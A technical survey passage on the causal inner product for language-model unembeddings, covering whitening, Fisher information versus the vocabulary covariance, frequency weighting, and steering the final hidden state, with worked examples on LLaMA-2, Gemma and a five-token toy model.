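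*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) examined 28 semantic scales on which people had rated words. Projections of the word embeddings onto the corresponding directions correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7. Many pairs of directions had cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, and the human ratings were also correlated across scales. The paper applied the whitening of Park and colleagues and concluded that the mild non-orthogonality reflects the meanings of words rather than noise. If the scales count as causally separable, this is evidence against the sampling assumption.

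### The free diagonal

The premises don't determine D. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d+1)/2 free entries, and requiring d directions to be orthogonal imposes d(d−1)/2 constraints, which leaves d free parameters. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these parameters, and they set D to the identity.

When concept i's direction has length one, the variance of its score over the vocabulary is 1/D_ii. Setting D to the identity therefore assumes that all the concepts' scores have equal variance over the vocabulary, or equivalently chooses a unit of length for each concept that makes the variances equal.

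The choice of D hardly matters for the d basis concepts. They are orthogonal for every D, and multiplying u_i by C⁻¹ or any other valid M gives a steering vector in the same direction. D matters for directions that combine several concepts. In the original coordinates of the five-token example, C⁻¹ is 5 times the identity, but the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 4 is also a valid causal inner product. The direction from "king" to "Queen", (1, 1), makes an angle of 45 degrees with the gender direction under the first and 63 degrees under the second. Its steering vector is (5, 5) under the first, which changes gender and capitalisation equally, and (1, 4) under the second, which changes capitalisation four times as much as gender.

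Despite this freedom, the premises rule out most inner products. The Euclidean product is causal only if the directions of the separable concepts are orthogonal eigenvectors of C, a condition most covariance matrices would not satisfy.

### The experiments on LLaMA-2 and Gemma

Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 Meta model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. They collected word pairs for 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, gender, capitalisation, countries and their capitals, common and rare synonyms, and four pairs of languages. Most of the pairs came from an existing set of word analogies, and ChatGPT-4 generated many of the others. Both words had to be single tokens, which excluded words such as "princess". Each concept had between 4 pairs (pronouns and possessives) and 63 pairs (singular and plural nouns), and gender had 11.

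Park and colleagues first tested whether the pairs for a concept share a direction. For each pair, they averaged the differences of the concept's other pairs and projected that pair's difference onto this average, using the causal inner product. They compared the results with those for 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the real pairs were much better aligned with the concept direction than the random ones. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

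They then plotted the absolute values of the inner products between the 27 concept directions as a heatmap. Most were close to zero. The larger values formed blocks of related concepts, such as the ten verb concepts and the four language pairs. Capitalisation also overlapped with every language pair except French–Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, while English and German each have their own.

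The Euclidean inner product worked fairly well on LLaMA-2, with most separable concepts close to orthogonal under it too. This surprised Park and colleagues, who suggest that the initialisation or some implicit regularisation had made the covariance nearly isotropic. The causal product still did better in two ways. The direction from common to rare words had high Euclidean cosines with many separable concepts, but much smaller ones under the causal product. English–French had low Euclidean cosines with the other language pairs, but under the causal product it overlapped with the two other pairs that involve French and not with German–Spanish.

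On Gemma-2B, a Google model from 2024, the Euclidean heatmap no longer reflected the meanings of the concepts, while the causal one still did. Park and colleagues point out that Gemma uses the same vectors for reading tokens and for predicting them, which may make the origin of the space meaningful. The origin can't fully explain the result, because concept directions are differences between token vectors, so any vector common to all tokens cancels. To explain it, sharing the vectors would also have to stretch the vocabulary more in some directions than in others.

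Park and colleagues tested concept directions as probes by computing the dot product of the French–Spanish direction with the vectors for 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts from Wikipedia. The sign of the dot product separated the two languages, while the dot product with the gender direction didn't. This supports the claim that the concept has a direction, but the test doesn't involve the causal inner product, so the result would be the same for any choice of M.

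For the steering test, ChatGPT-4 wrote sentence openings that should continue with "king", and Park and colleagues kept the 15 for which LLaMA-2's most likely next word was "king". Examples are "Long live the" and "Arthur was a legendary". They added the steering vector C⁻¹u for a concept, multiplied by up to 0.4. Steering towards female raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" but barely changed those of "King" against "king". Steering towards upper case raised the second but barely changed the first, and steering from French to Spanish changed neither.

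The 15 contexts provide less evidence than 15 independent tests would, because a step in λ changes the log-odds of two given tokens by the same amount in every context. The contexts differ only in their starting log-odds, so the test in effect checks that a few entries of the kind shown in the heatmap are small. The list of the most likely words does depend on the context. After "Long live the", a multiplier of 0.2 made "queen" the most likely next word and moved "king" to fifth place. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "woman" ranked above "queen" even at 0.4.

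Park and colleagues also checked the sampling assumption by plotting the scores of all 32,000 tokens on pairs of concepts. The scores were uncorrelated for separable concepts and correlated for others. But with M = C⁻¹, the covariance of two scores is u_WᵀC⁻¹CC⁻¹u_Z = u_WᵀC⁻¹u_Z, the inner product already shown in the heatmap, so the check adds no independent evidence.

Many later tests of the causal inner product still use LLaMA-2 and the first Gemma, although much more capable models have since replaced them. The follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), estimated Gemma's vectors for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy from general to specific. It reported that hierarchical relations appear as orthogonality. For example, the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to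 the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". It also reported that categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a simplex, which generalises a triangle to more dimensions.

### Does whitening make everything orthogonal?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues dispute these findings in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post for the 2025 ICLR conference. They argue that whitening in a high-dimensional space makes almost all directions almost orthogonal, whatever the words mean. To show this, they ran the follow-up paper's code on other word lists. One list grouped emotions under joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Another had five nonsense categories of about a hundred random words each. One of these categories began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", according to an earlier version of the post, *The Geometry of Feelings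 and Nonsense in Large Language Models*.

The nonsense categories showed the same orthogonality as the animals and also formed simplices. The vectors for joy and sadness were orthogonal, although Golechha and colleagues expected opposites to point in opposite directions. When they replaced the trained unembedding matrix with a random one, they found the same geometry.

If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens and its unembedding vectors were in general position, whitening would make the difference vectors of any two word pairs with no word in common exactly orthogonal. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so only near-orthogonality is possible. The dot products between whitened token vectors form a matrix that is V times a projection of rank d, where V is the vocabulary size. In a projection matrix, the squared entries of each row add up to that row's diagonal entry,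 which limits the off-diagonal entries. If the whitened vectors have roughly equal lengths, the typical cosine between two tokens is about √(1/d − 1/V). For LLaMA-2 this is 0.015, and it doesn't depend on how training arranged the tokens.

The near-zero entries in the heatmap are therefore weak evidence that the model represents separable concepts as orthogonal, because whitening would produce most of them anyway. This also weakens the comparison on Gemma-2B, where the Euclidean product failed and the causal one succeeded, insofar as that comparison relies on these entries.

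The result for joy and sadness is less damaging than the one for random words. In the follow-up paper, each vector represents membership in a category, so the contrast between joy and sadness is the difference between their vectors, which changes sign when the two are swapped.

The best reply is based on the nonzero entries. In a conference talk with the same title as the follow-up paper, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) compared three heatmaps for Gemma-2B, showing the distances between concepts in WordNet, the cosines between the concepts' vectors, and, as a control, the cosines between shuffled vectors. They presented the second heatmap as capturing the semantic relations in the first. High dimension alone can't produce a pattern that follows the WordNet hierarchy.

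Shared words can give two concept directions a nonzero cosine even if whitening makes all token vectors exactly orthogonal and equally long. In that case, the differences "accepts" minus "accept" and "accepted" minus "accept" have a cosine of ½, because "accept" occurs in both. If two concepts use the same list of base verbs, their average directions also have a cosine of ½. Part of the verb block in the LLaMA-2 heatmap could arise in this way, and so could the overlap between English–French and French–German, to the extent that their lists share French words. The WordNet concepts have a similar problem, since every word for a mammal is also a word for an animal. A full control would use random words with the same overlaps between categories.

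The leave-one-out test largely avoids this problem. Two pairs for the same concept usually have no word in common, so whitening by itself would make their differences nearly orthogonal. Their alignment is evidence of a shared direction, and the random pairs in the comparison went through the same whitening. (The relation between things and their colours is a doubtful case, because a word such as "black" can occur in several pairs.)

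Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, provide evidence for hierarchical structure without relying on overlapping lists. They took small trees from WordNet whose nodes are single-token words, such as "organism", "plant", "animal", "bird" and "fish". They confirmed that words closer together in the tree occur together more often, and proved that, under this assumption, the main directions of variation should separate large branches before smaller ones. They found this pattern in word2vec, an older method that computes word vectors from co-occurrence statistics, and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B. In the example tree, the second component separated animals from plants, and the next two separated birds from fish and flowers from trees.

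This supports the reply and weakens the original interpretation. The hierarchy is present in the unembedding vectors, but Nava and Wyart conclude that it need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions or any mechanism specific to hierarchies, because word-pair statistics are enough to explain it. Yao and colleagues see the dispute as being about which inner product supports the orthogonality claim, since vectors can be orthogonal under one inner product but not another.

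### Comparing the identity with whitening

Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, tested whether whitening makes a practical difference. They also wanted to remove the restriction to pairs of single tokens, because no such pair expresses truthfulness, and "king" and "queen" could stand for gender, for words beginning with k and q, or for neighbouring playing cards. Their method takes prompts that contrast in one concept, subtracts the hidden states, divides each difference by its length and adds up the results. They measured length with the identity matrix, which gives the Euclidean length, and with C, which gives the standard deviation of the logit changes over the vocabulary.

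On the 7B and 13B chat versions of LLaMA-2, the two choices gave nearly the same directions for truthfulness and for utility (how pleasant a described situation is). Both also agreed closely with the plain average of the differences, especially from the middle layers to the last. Nguyen and Leng attribute this to the narrow range of the singular values of the centred vocabulary matrix, which makes C close to a multiple of the identity. This fits the earlier finding that the Euclidean product worked fairly well on LLaMA-2.

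However, the experiment is a mild test of whitening, because the matrix affects only the weight of each difference in the sum, not its direction. In the method of Park and colleagues, C⁻¹ multiplies the concept direction and can turn it. For example, let C be diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and take the two differences (1, 0) and (0, 1). Dividing them by their Euclidean lengths gives the sum (1, 1), and dividing by their lengths under C gives (½, 1), which is 18 degrees away. Multiplying (1, 1) by C⁻¹ gives (¼, 1), which is 31 degrees away. When the differences all point in similar directions, as they should for a well-defined concept, the effect of the weights shrinks, but the effect of multiplying by C⁻¹ doesn't. The experiment also leaves out Gemma, where the Euclidean heatmap had failed.

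Nguyen and Leng repeated the steering test with the 15 "king" contexts on LLaMA-2-7B, using directions from hidden states in place of C⁻¹u. Their vectors moved the log-odds as intended for gender and capitalisation but changed them little for French–Spanish. Directions from principal component analysis, a standard alternative, moved the log-odds for gender and capitalisation the wrong way. At least on this model, a steering vector built without C can therefore pass the test.

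Work on sparse autoencoders also provides evidence in favour of whitening. These networks learn to rewrite each vector as a combination of a few features, which researchers then try to interpret. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained them on unembedding vectors with and without whitening. Without it, the features were completely different and had no apparent meaning. An autoencoder learns by reducing the Euclidean error of its reconstructions, so without whitening, the directions in which the unembedding vectors vary most dominate its training. The result shows that the Euclidean geometry of these vectors reflected their meaning poorly. The experiment doesn't test whether the directions of separable concepts are orthogonal under C⁻¹, or whether weighting all tokens equally is better than other weightings.

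## The two forms compared as covariances with different token weights

C and F(λ) are covariances of the same unembedding vectors and differ only in their token weights. C weights all V tokens equally, while F(λ) weights them by their current probabilities. The causal inner product applies C⁻¹ to differences between unembedding vectors, but F applies to steps in λ, so comparing the two forms requires converting between these two kinds of vectors.

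### Two lengths for the same step

The causal inner product turns a concept direction u into the steering vector δ = C⁻¹u. In reverse, a step δ corresponds to the difference u = Cδ, whose squared length is

uᵀC⁻¹u = δᵀCC⁻¹Cδ = δᵀCδ.

An inner product that uses C⁻¹ on unembedding differences therefore uses C on steps in λ. Xu calls this the dual inner product. By the same argument, an inner product that uses F⁻¹ on unembedding differences uses F on steps in λ.

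Xu sets the pairwise sum for F beside the one for C, which gives every pair the same weight:

δᵀCδ = Σ (1/V²) (δ·(γ_y − γ_y′))² and δᵀFδ = Σ p_y p_y′ (δ·(γ_y − γ_y′))²,

where each unordered pair appears once. In Llama-3.1-8B, every pair has weight 6 × 10⁻¹¹ in the first sum. After "She poured the milk into the", the pair "cup" and "glass" has weight ¼ in the second. A change that raises the "cup" logit by ε and lowers the "glass" logit by ε has variance ε² under F and 0.000016 ε² under C. The same change applied to two tokens that are very unlikely here has the same variance under C and almost none under F.

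Xu points out that V δᵀCδ, the squared length of the step δ under C multiplied by V, is the squared Aitchison distance between the old and new predictions. This distance is a standard way to compare lists of proportions using the logarithms of their ratios. Because log-odds are linear in λ, the equality is exact for steps of any length, and a given step produces the same distance in every context. The quadratic form in F only approximates the KL divergence, and it changes with λ.

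### C as the Fisher information at the uniform prediction

At λ = 0 every logit is zero, so every token has probability 1/V and

F(0) = C.

This follows directly from the definitions. Before the causal inner product existed, Volpi and Malagò (2019) showed the equivalent result for word embeddings in *Natural Alpha Embeddings*. For centred output vectors, the sum of v_y v_yᵀ is proportional to the Fisher information at the uniform distribution. Xu makes the connection for the causal inner product through temperature. Without bias terms, raising the temperature to T has the same effect on the prediction as dividing λ by T, so a high temperature moves every context towards λ = 0. As T grows, the KL divergence for a small change δ in λ, multiplied by T², approaches half of δᵀCδ.

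With bias terms b_y, the prediction at λ = 0 is proportional to exp(b_y) instead of uniform. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, treat this distribution as the base distribution of the model's last layer. F(0) is then the covariance under that distribution and generally differs from C.

Real context vectors stay far from λ = 0 because RMSNorm fixes the state's length, well away from zero, before the gain acts on it. Xu also notes that the probability is far from uniform and concentrates on a few plausible tokens.

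Xu's temperature experiment shows how much the softmax distribution must be flattened before C describes the effect of a change. In ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, it compares changes along the directions in which C is smallest with random changes of equal length. Measured by C, the effect of changes along those directions is 0.09 to 0.29 times that of the random changes. Measured by KL divergence at a temperature of 0.5, it is 3.6 to 10.4 times larger. The KL ratio matches the ratio under C only at a temperature of 8, where it is 0.09 to 0.30.

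The five-token example, where C is 0.2 times the identity, behaves the same way. Dividing λ = (−2, −2) by 8 gives (−0.25, −0.25), where the horizontal variance is 0.198, close to its value of 0.2 under C.

| | λ = 0 (C) | λ = (−2, −2) | λ = (−8, −8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal variance | 0.200 | 0.107 | 0.00042 |
| Covariance of the two coordinates | 0 | 0.012 | 0.00008 |
| Cheapest step that adds 1 to the log-odds of "queen" against "king" | (1, 0) | (1, −0.116) | (1, −0.200) |
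| Saving compared with (1, 0) | none | 1.3% | 4.0% |

The best step is the one with the smallest quadratic form. At (−2, −2), F is about half the size of C, and the best step under F tilts slightly downwards. Using (1, 0), the best step under C, increases the quadratic form under F by only 1.3 per cent. At (−8, −8), F is nearly 500 times smaller than C, but the best direction is still close to the one from C. In this example, C approximates the best direction well but not the size of the effect. The agreement on direction may not carry over to a real model, because the vocabulary here is nearly symmetric.

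### A ceiling and no useful floor

The ratio of F to C has an upper limit that holds in every context. Let s be the vector of logit changes δ·γ_y, and let s̃ be the same vector after subtracting its unweighted average. The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ gives zero when applied to a vector with equal entries, so replacing s by s̃ changes nothing:

δᵀF(λ)δ = s̃ᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)s̃ ≤ ½‖s̃‖² = (V/2) δᵀCδ.

The inequality holds because the largest eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ is at most ½. The last step uses the fact that C is the average over V tokens. Since this is true for every δ, F(λ) ⪯ (V/2)C.

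The bound holds all along the path from λ to λ + δ, so putting it into the integral formula for the KL divergence gives

KL(p_λ ‖ p_λ+δ) ≤ (V/4) δᵀCδ

for steps of any length. This is the earlier bound of a quarter of the squared logit changes, with the changes centred. For Llama-3.1-8B, V/4 is 32,064.

The change between "cup" and "glass" has variance ε² under F and 2ε²/V under C, so its ratio reaches the ceiling of V/2. A step in 4,096 dimensions usually can't change two logits and leave the other 128,254 unchanged, so the largest ratio in a trained model should be lower. In the five-token example the ceiling is 2.5. At (0, −8), where "king" and "queen" each have almost half the probability, the horizontal variance under F is 1.24 times its value under C.

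There is no matching lower bound that holds for all λ, because F goes to zero as λ grows in a direction that favours a single token, while C stays the same. In any one context, F is at least V p_min C, where p_min is the probability of the least likely token. This holds because each token's weight is at least p_min, and the variance is the smallest mean squared distance to any fixed point. At (−8, −8) the bound guarantees only that F is at least 0.0000006 times C, while the actual ratio is about 0.002.

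A small enough δᵀCδ therefore guarantees a small KL divergence, though with a factor of V/4 the step may have to be very small. The KL divergence can still be small when δᵀCδ is large, because the logits that changed may all belong to tokens with negligible probability.

### Where the two disagree in trained models

Xu folded the gain of the final normalisation into the unembedding vectors, then measured the ratio of the two forms along the eigenvectors of C. Xu sorted these directions from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest and divided them into twenty equal bands. For each of 1,024 web documents, Xu replaced the part of the final state in one band with its average over a separate set of documents, using eight random subspaces of the same size as controls.

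Over most of the spectrum, the ratio of F to C stayed within about a factor of two of the ratio for random subspaces. It rose steeply in the last few bands and peaked in the bottom one, at 12 to 38 times the random value in one of the runs. Changes in the bottom band moved the logits less than random changes of equal Euclidean length, but they changed the prediction several times more in all ten models.

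The likely reason is that the leading candidates differ along directions in which the vocabulary as a whole varies little. Xu took the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two most likely tokens in each document and measured what share of its squared length lay in the bottom band. This share was several times the 5 per cent expected for a random direction. For two tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, it was below 5 per cent.

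This result is an average over documents that varied a good deal. The bottom band's total effect on the prediction exceeded that of random changes in only 47 to 68 per cent of documents, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss. Which directions fall into the bottom band depends on the coordinates, because Xu sorted them by Euclidean singular values, but the ratio of F to C for any given step does not.

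### Weighting tokens by frequency

A third option, between equal weights and the current prediction, is to weight each token by how often it occurs in text. Like equal weights, this gives one matrix for all contexts.

Yokoi, Bao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Zipfian Whitening* that weighting all words equally treats a list of words as if it were a sample of language. In large English corpora, "the" makes up about 6 per cent of all words and "isotropy" is over a million times rarer, but equal weighting gives both the same weight in the mean and the covariance. To illustrate the difference, they sampled fifty words uniformly and fifty in proportion to their frequency. The uniform sample included "rubato", "monocyte" and "hexahedron", and the frequency-weighted one included "the", "station" and "debate".

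Their remedy is ordinary whitening with frequency weights in every average, which differs from the operation behind the causal inner product only in the weights. They tested it on STS-B, a benchmark that compares the similarity of sentence vectors with human ratings of sentence similarity. For BERT and RoBERTa, whose vectors depend on context, whitening all occurrences of tokens in a corpus already weights tokens by frequency, so for the uniform version they scaled each vector by the inverse of its token's frequency.

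| Vectors | Unprocessed | Uniform whitening | Frequency-weighted whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 46.2 | 52.2 | 66.9 |
| word2vec | 57.0 | 56.0 | 66.5 |
| BERT-base | 63.8 | 60.5 | 64.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 60.8 | 61.3 | 65.6 |

Frequency weighting was better in every row, and uniform whitening did worse than no whitening in two of them. The margins are large for the older word vectors, GloVe and word2vec, but only a few points for BERT and RoBERTa. However, vectors that emphasise informative words score higher on this benchmark, and it does not test next-token predictions or the orthogonality of concepts.

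Volpi and Malagò had earlier compared the two sets of weights on word similarity. They trained GloVe vectors on Wikipedia and calculated the similarity of two words using the Fisher information at either the uniform distribution or the word-frequency distribution. With 200-dimensional vectors, the frequency version correlated better with human ratings on all five test sets, by 1.1 to 2.4 points out of 100. Some of this small gain could come from tuning, because the scores are the best over the values of another parameter in their method.

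Oyama and colleagues give the frequency-weighted covariance a meaning in terms of KL divergence. Suppose some vector λ₀ makes the model predict the overall token frequencies q. The second-order formula at λ₀ then gives

2 KL(p_λ ‖ q) ≈ (λ − λ₀)ᵀ F(λ₀) (λ − λ₀),

and F(λ₀) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors with frequency weights. The left-hand side is twice the information gain, which measures how far the context has moved the prediction from the general frequencies. After a linear transformation by the square root of F(λ₀), the squared distance from λ₀ is therefore approximately twice the information gain.

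"Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain" tested the relation between a word vector's length and the word's information gain on 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors, trained on 17 million words. Skip-gram uses two sets of vectors to predict a word's neighbours, and the word's own vector corresponds to λ. Even without the transformation, the squared length of a word's vector rose almost linearly with its information gain, with an R² of 0.83 for words that occurred more than 1,000 times. A test of the formula itself gave a slope of 0.91, where the theory predicts 1. Context-independent words such as "the" and "of" had information gains near zero, while specialised words had values above 10 nats.

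The relationship is much weaker for the final states of language models. The R² between information gain and squared distance was between 0.05 and 0.56 for BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Llama 2. Whitening raised it from 0.05 to 0.43 for GPT-2, hardly changed it for Llama 2, and lowered it for BERT and RoBERTa. Oyama and colleagues consider that an approximate linear relationship holds overall, but these numbers don't give that much support. One likely problem is that a typical context is several nats away from the token frequencies, where the quadratic formula is unreliable. The model may also have no context that predicts the token frequencies, so Oyama and colleagues used the context whose prediction came closest.

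Xu's experiment gives better evidence that frequency weights bring the covariance closer to F than equal weights do. Xu drew pairs of tokens in proportion to their average probability over documents and measured how much of their difference lay in the bottom band. The share was 7.2 to 10.8 times that of uniformly drawn pairs. For the two leading candidates in a particular document, the share was 1.29 to 1.59 times that of the pairs drawn by average probability. By this measure, most of F's departure from C comes from which tokens are common in general, and less comes from the current context.

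### The average prediction

The law of total covariance relates the frequency-weighted covariance to F exactly. Draw a context at random from a body of text, then a token from the model's prediction for that context. The token's overall distribution is the average prediction p̄, which should be close to the token frequencies for a well-trained model. Each context has its own mean μ and covariance F, and E[γγᵀ | λ] = F(λ) + μμᵀ. Averaging over contexts and subtracting the product of the overall means gives

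Cov_p̄(γ) = E[F(λ)] + Cov(μ(λ)).

The first term is the average Fisher information. The second is the covariance of the mean unembedding vectors between contexts.

For example, suppose a text contains only two kinds of context, equally common. One has λ = (−2, −2) and favours "king", and the other has λ = (2, −2) and favours "queen". The horizontal variance is 0.107 in both. The horizontal means are 0.155 and 0.845, and the difference between them adds 0.119, so the variance under the average prediction is 0.226. More than half of this comes from the difference between the contexts, which does not affect how far a small step would move either prediction. The vertical means are equal, and the vertical variance under the average prediction is 0.107.

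The covariance under the average prediction is therefore never smaller than the average F in any direction. To second order, half its quadratic form is an upper bound on the KL divergence averaged over contexts, without the factor V/2 that C requires. The bound is loose along directions that the model uses to distinguish contexts, which are often the ones of interest in steering. Computing the average KL divergence of a small step accurately requires E[F] itself, which is also a single fixed matrix. Xu uses E[F] to define the ratio of the two forms along a direction.

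### What orthogonality means in each form

Two steps δ and ε are orthogonal under F if δᵀFε = 0, which means that the logit changes they cause are uncorrelated under the current prediction. In that case

½(δ+ε)ᵀF(δ+ε) = ½δᵀFδ + ½εᵀFε,

so their KL costs add, to second order. At (−2, −2), the steps (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are not orthogonal under F. Each costs 0.00054 nats, and together they cost 0.00120, which is more than the sum of 0.00107.

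The same two steps are orthogonal under C. By the theorem for the causal inner product, the horizontal step therefore does not change the log-odds of "King" against "king", but the theorem does not limit the KL divergence.

The two kinds of orthogonality can conflict. At (−2, −2), the gender step that changes the prediction least is (1, −0.116), which lowers the log-odds of "King" against "king" by 0.116. The step (1, 0) keeps those log-odds fixed but changes the prediction 1.3 per cent more. A user who wants the smallest total change in the prediction would choose the first step, and one who wants the log-odds of capitalisation to stay exactly the same would choose the second.

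The causal argument would lead to F⁻¹ instead of C⁻¹ if words drawn from p_λ satisfied its premises. Only the sampling assumption, that the scores of separable concepts are uncorrelated, depends on how the words are drawn. Park and colleagues chose uniform draws because this assumption may fail in running text. p_λ predicts the next word in a single context, so its probability is usually concentrated on far fewer words than in running text as a whole. If the context is a French text about a king, the likely words are both French and male.

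Without bias terms, the softmax does guarantee the assumption among four tokens that cover every combination of two concepts and whose unembedding vectors form a parallelogram. The log-odds of female against male are then the same for the lower-case pair as for the capitalised pair, whatever λ is. At (−2, −2), "queen" has 11.9 per cent of the probability of its pair and so does "Queen". Gender and capitalisation are therefore independent among the four words in every context. The correlation in the five-token example comes entirely from "the", which lies above the mean on both axes. A real vocabulary has many neutral tokens and incomplete sets of combinations, so such correlations can arise in many more ways.

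If the sampling assumption held under p_λ, the same derivation would give F(λ) = HD(λ)⁻¹Hᵀ, where H contains the same concept directions as for C and only the diagonal matrix D(λ) depends on the context. Then F⁻¹u and C⁻¹u would point in the same direction for each of the basis concepts. The tilt of F⁻¹u away from C⁻¹u is therefore a direct sign that the assumption fails in that context.

### Log-odds or probabilities

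In their 2026 paper on softmax geometry, Park and colleagues object to judging interventions by log-odds, as three of them had done in the paper on the causal inner product. Their first reason is that the probabilities of two words can shift while their log-odds stay the same. For example, the step (1, 0) from (−2, −2) lowers the probability of "king" from 70.2 to 56.3 per cent and that of "King" from 9.5 to 7.6 per cent. The probability of the neutral word "the" rises from 9.5 to 12.6 per cent, although a change of gender shouldn't affect it.

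Their second reason is that a change in log-odds isn't proportional to the resulting change in probability. The step (1, 0) adds 1 to the log-odds of "queen" against "king" at every point, but it changes the prediction by 0.065 nats at (−2, −2) and by only 0.0003 nats at (−8, −8), over 200 times less.

Both points are correct, but they don't contradict the original theorem, which concerns conditional probabilities. Given that the next word is either "king" or "King", the probability of "King" stays the same as λ moves along the gender steering vector. In the example it is 11.9 per cent before and after the step. The objection rules out using C to predict how much a step will change the whole output, because C contains no information about which tokens are likely. It is a much weaker objection to using C to describe how concepts relate to each other.

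A fixed matrix such as C⁻¹ lets one compare concepts or draw a heatmap without first choosing a context. Under F⁻¹, the cosine between the gender and capitalisation directions is −0.12 at (−2, −2), +0.12 at (2, −2), −0.20 at (−8, −8) and 0 at the origin, so whether the model represents the two concepts as orthogonal depends on the context. In the example with "father", "uncle", "mother" and "aunt", the squared length of the gender direction under F⁻¹ is about 22,000 in the context that predicts a male relative and 4 where all four words are equally likely, while under C⁻¹ it is 4 in both.

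Any fixed matrix has this advantage, so it isn't a reason to prefer equal weights. The argument from reparametrisation isn't one either. It rules out the Euclidean inner product, because a change of coordinates can change its values. But the values given by C and F stay the same, as do those given by every covariance whose weights don't depend on the coordinates, including the frequency-weighted one.

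Picozzi makes a related distinction. Every Riemannian metric transforms consistently under a change of coordinates, but Chentsov proved that only the Fisher–Rao metric, up to scale, also stays the same when outcomes are split into finer ones in fixed proportions. For example, if "queen" in the five-token vocabulary is replaced with two identical tokens, each with a bias of −log 2, each always receives half of the old probability, and F is the same in every context. But C is now an average over six tokens, and the cosine between gender and capitalisation under C⁻¹ rises from 0 to 0.17, although the only change to the model's predictions is that "queen" is split in two.

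Xu notes that the unembedding matrix has padding and reserved rows, and that the padding rows have an average probability below 3 × 10⁻⁷. Each padding row has as much weight in C as a word's row but contributes almost nothing to F. Before using C, one should at least remove the rows that don't correspond to words. Weighting tokens by their average predicted probability avoids the problem, but it brings back the correlations in ordinary text that Park and colleagues wanted to exclude by sampling from the vocabulary.

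Xu also tested fixed matrices by removing directions from the unembedding matrix without retraining and measuring the rise in next-token loss. Removing the fifth of the directions with the smallest eigenvalues of C raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than removing random directions. When the same directions were ranked by the average KL divergence caused by removing them, estimated once with F on 512 documents, the loss was 0.07 to 0.28 nats lower than with random removal. A single ranking for all contexts was therefore good enough when its weights came from the model's predictions.

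A third method, which uses equal token weights, did slightly better in most of the models. It combines C with the spread of the actual states, so it removes a direction only if the states vary little along it or the logits respond little to it. Replacing C with the average F rarely improved this method, so equal weights did little harm to compression once the method accounted for the spread of the states.

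## Steering the final hidden state with each matrix

Steering at the final layer means adding a step δ to the final hidden state λ to change the model's output. The local covariance F(λ), the vocabulary covariance C and ordinary Euclidean length generally give different steps for the same goal, but all three steps solve the same kind of optimisation problem.

### One problem, three steps

Let β be a vector whose dot product with λ measures a concept. For a single pair of words, such as "father" and "mother", β can be the difference between their unembedding vectors, and the score β·λ is then their log-odds. For other concepts, researchers fit β to examples and call it a linear probe. The goal is to raise the score by a set amount ρ while changing the prediction as little as possible:

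minimise ½ δᵀMδ subject to β·δ = ρ.

The matrix M sets the measure of change. A Lagrange multiplier ν turns the problem into the condition Mδ = νβ, so δ is a multiple of M⁻¹β. Putting this into the constraint gives ν = ρ/(βᵀM⁻¹β), and therefore

δ = ρ M⁻¹β / (βᵀM⁻¹β).

With M = F(λ), the objective is the KL divergence to second order, and the step is in the direction F⁻¹β. With M = C, the matrix the causal inner product uses for steps in λ, the direction is C⁻¹β. With M equal to the identity matrix, the direction is β.

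In the original coordinates of the five-token example, C is a multiple of the identity, so C⁻¹β and β point in the same direction. They point in different directions in the transformed coordinates, where "King" minus "king" is (½, 1). The table compares the steps that add 1 to the log-odds of "queen" against "king", for which β = (1, 0), in the context where "king" has a probability of 70 per cent.

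| Matrix | Step in transformed coordinates | Same step in original coordinates | Quadratic value (nats) | Exact KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(λ) | (1, −0.616) | (1, −0.116) | 0.0530 | 0.0647 |
| C | (1, −0.5) | (1, 0) | 0.0537 | 0.0654 |
| Identity | (1, 0) | (1, ½) | 0.0734 | 0.0860 |

The steps from F and C have the same effect in both coordinate systems, but the effect of the Euclidean step depends on the coordinates. In the transformed coordinates, it also raises the log-odds of "King" against "king" by ½ and changes the prediction a third more than the best step does.

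Wang and colleagues derive how much larger ½δᵀFδ is for any other step δ that meets the constraint than for the best step δ*. Let e be the difference between the two steps. Both raise the score by ρ, so β·e = 0. Since Fδ* is a multiple of β, the cross term eᵀFδ* vanishes, and the increase is exactly ½eᵀFe. A step can therefore point in a very different direction from δ* with only a small increase, provided e lies along nearly null directions of F.

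To second order, the ratio of the KL divergence caused by a step computed from a matrix M to the minimum is one plus the squared coefficient of variation (variance divided by squared mean) of the eigenvalues of M⁻¹F. The weights in this mean and variance depend on how β is spread over the eigenvectors. If M is a constant multiple of F, the ratio is one. If all the eigenvalues lie between a and b, the ratio is at most (a + b)²/(4ab). In the five-token example, the eigenvalues of C⁻¹F are 0.60 and 0.475, so the causal step's KL divergence is at most 1.4 per cent above the minimum for any β.

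The two steps can differ much more in trained models. In one run, Xu measured a ratio of F to C in the bottom band of directions that was 12 to 38 times the ratio for random directions. If the largest eigenvalue were 30 times the smallest, the causal step could produce up to eight times the minimum KL divergence. The true range of eigenvalues is probably wider, since Xu's figures are averages over many directions and documents.

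### Moving the mean in a straight line

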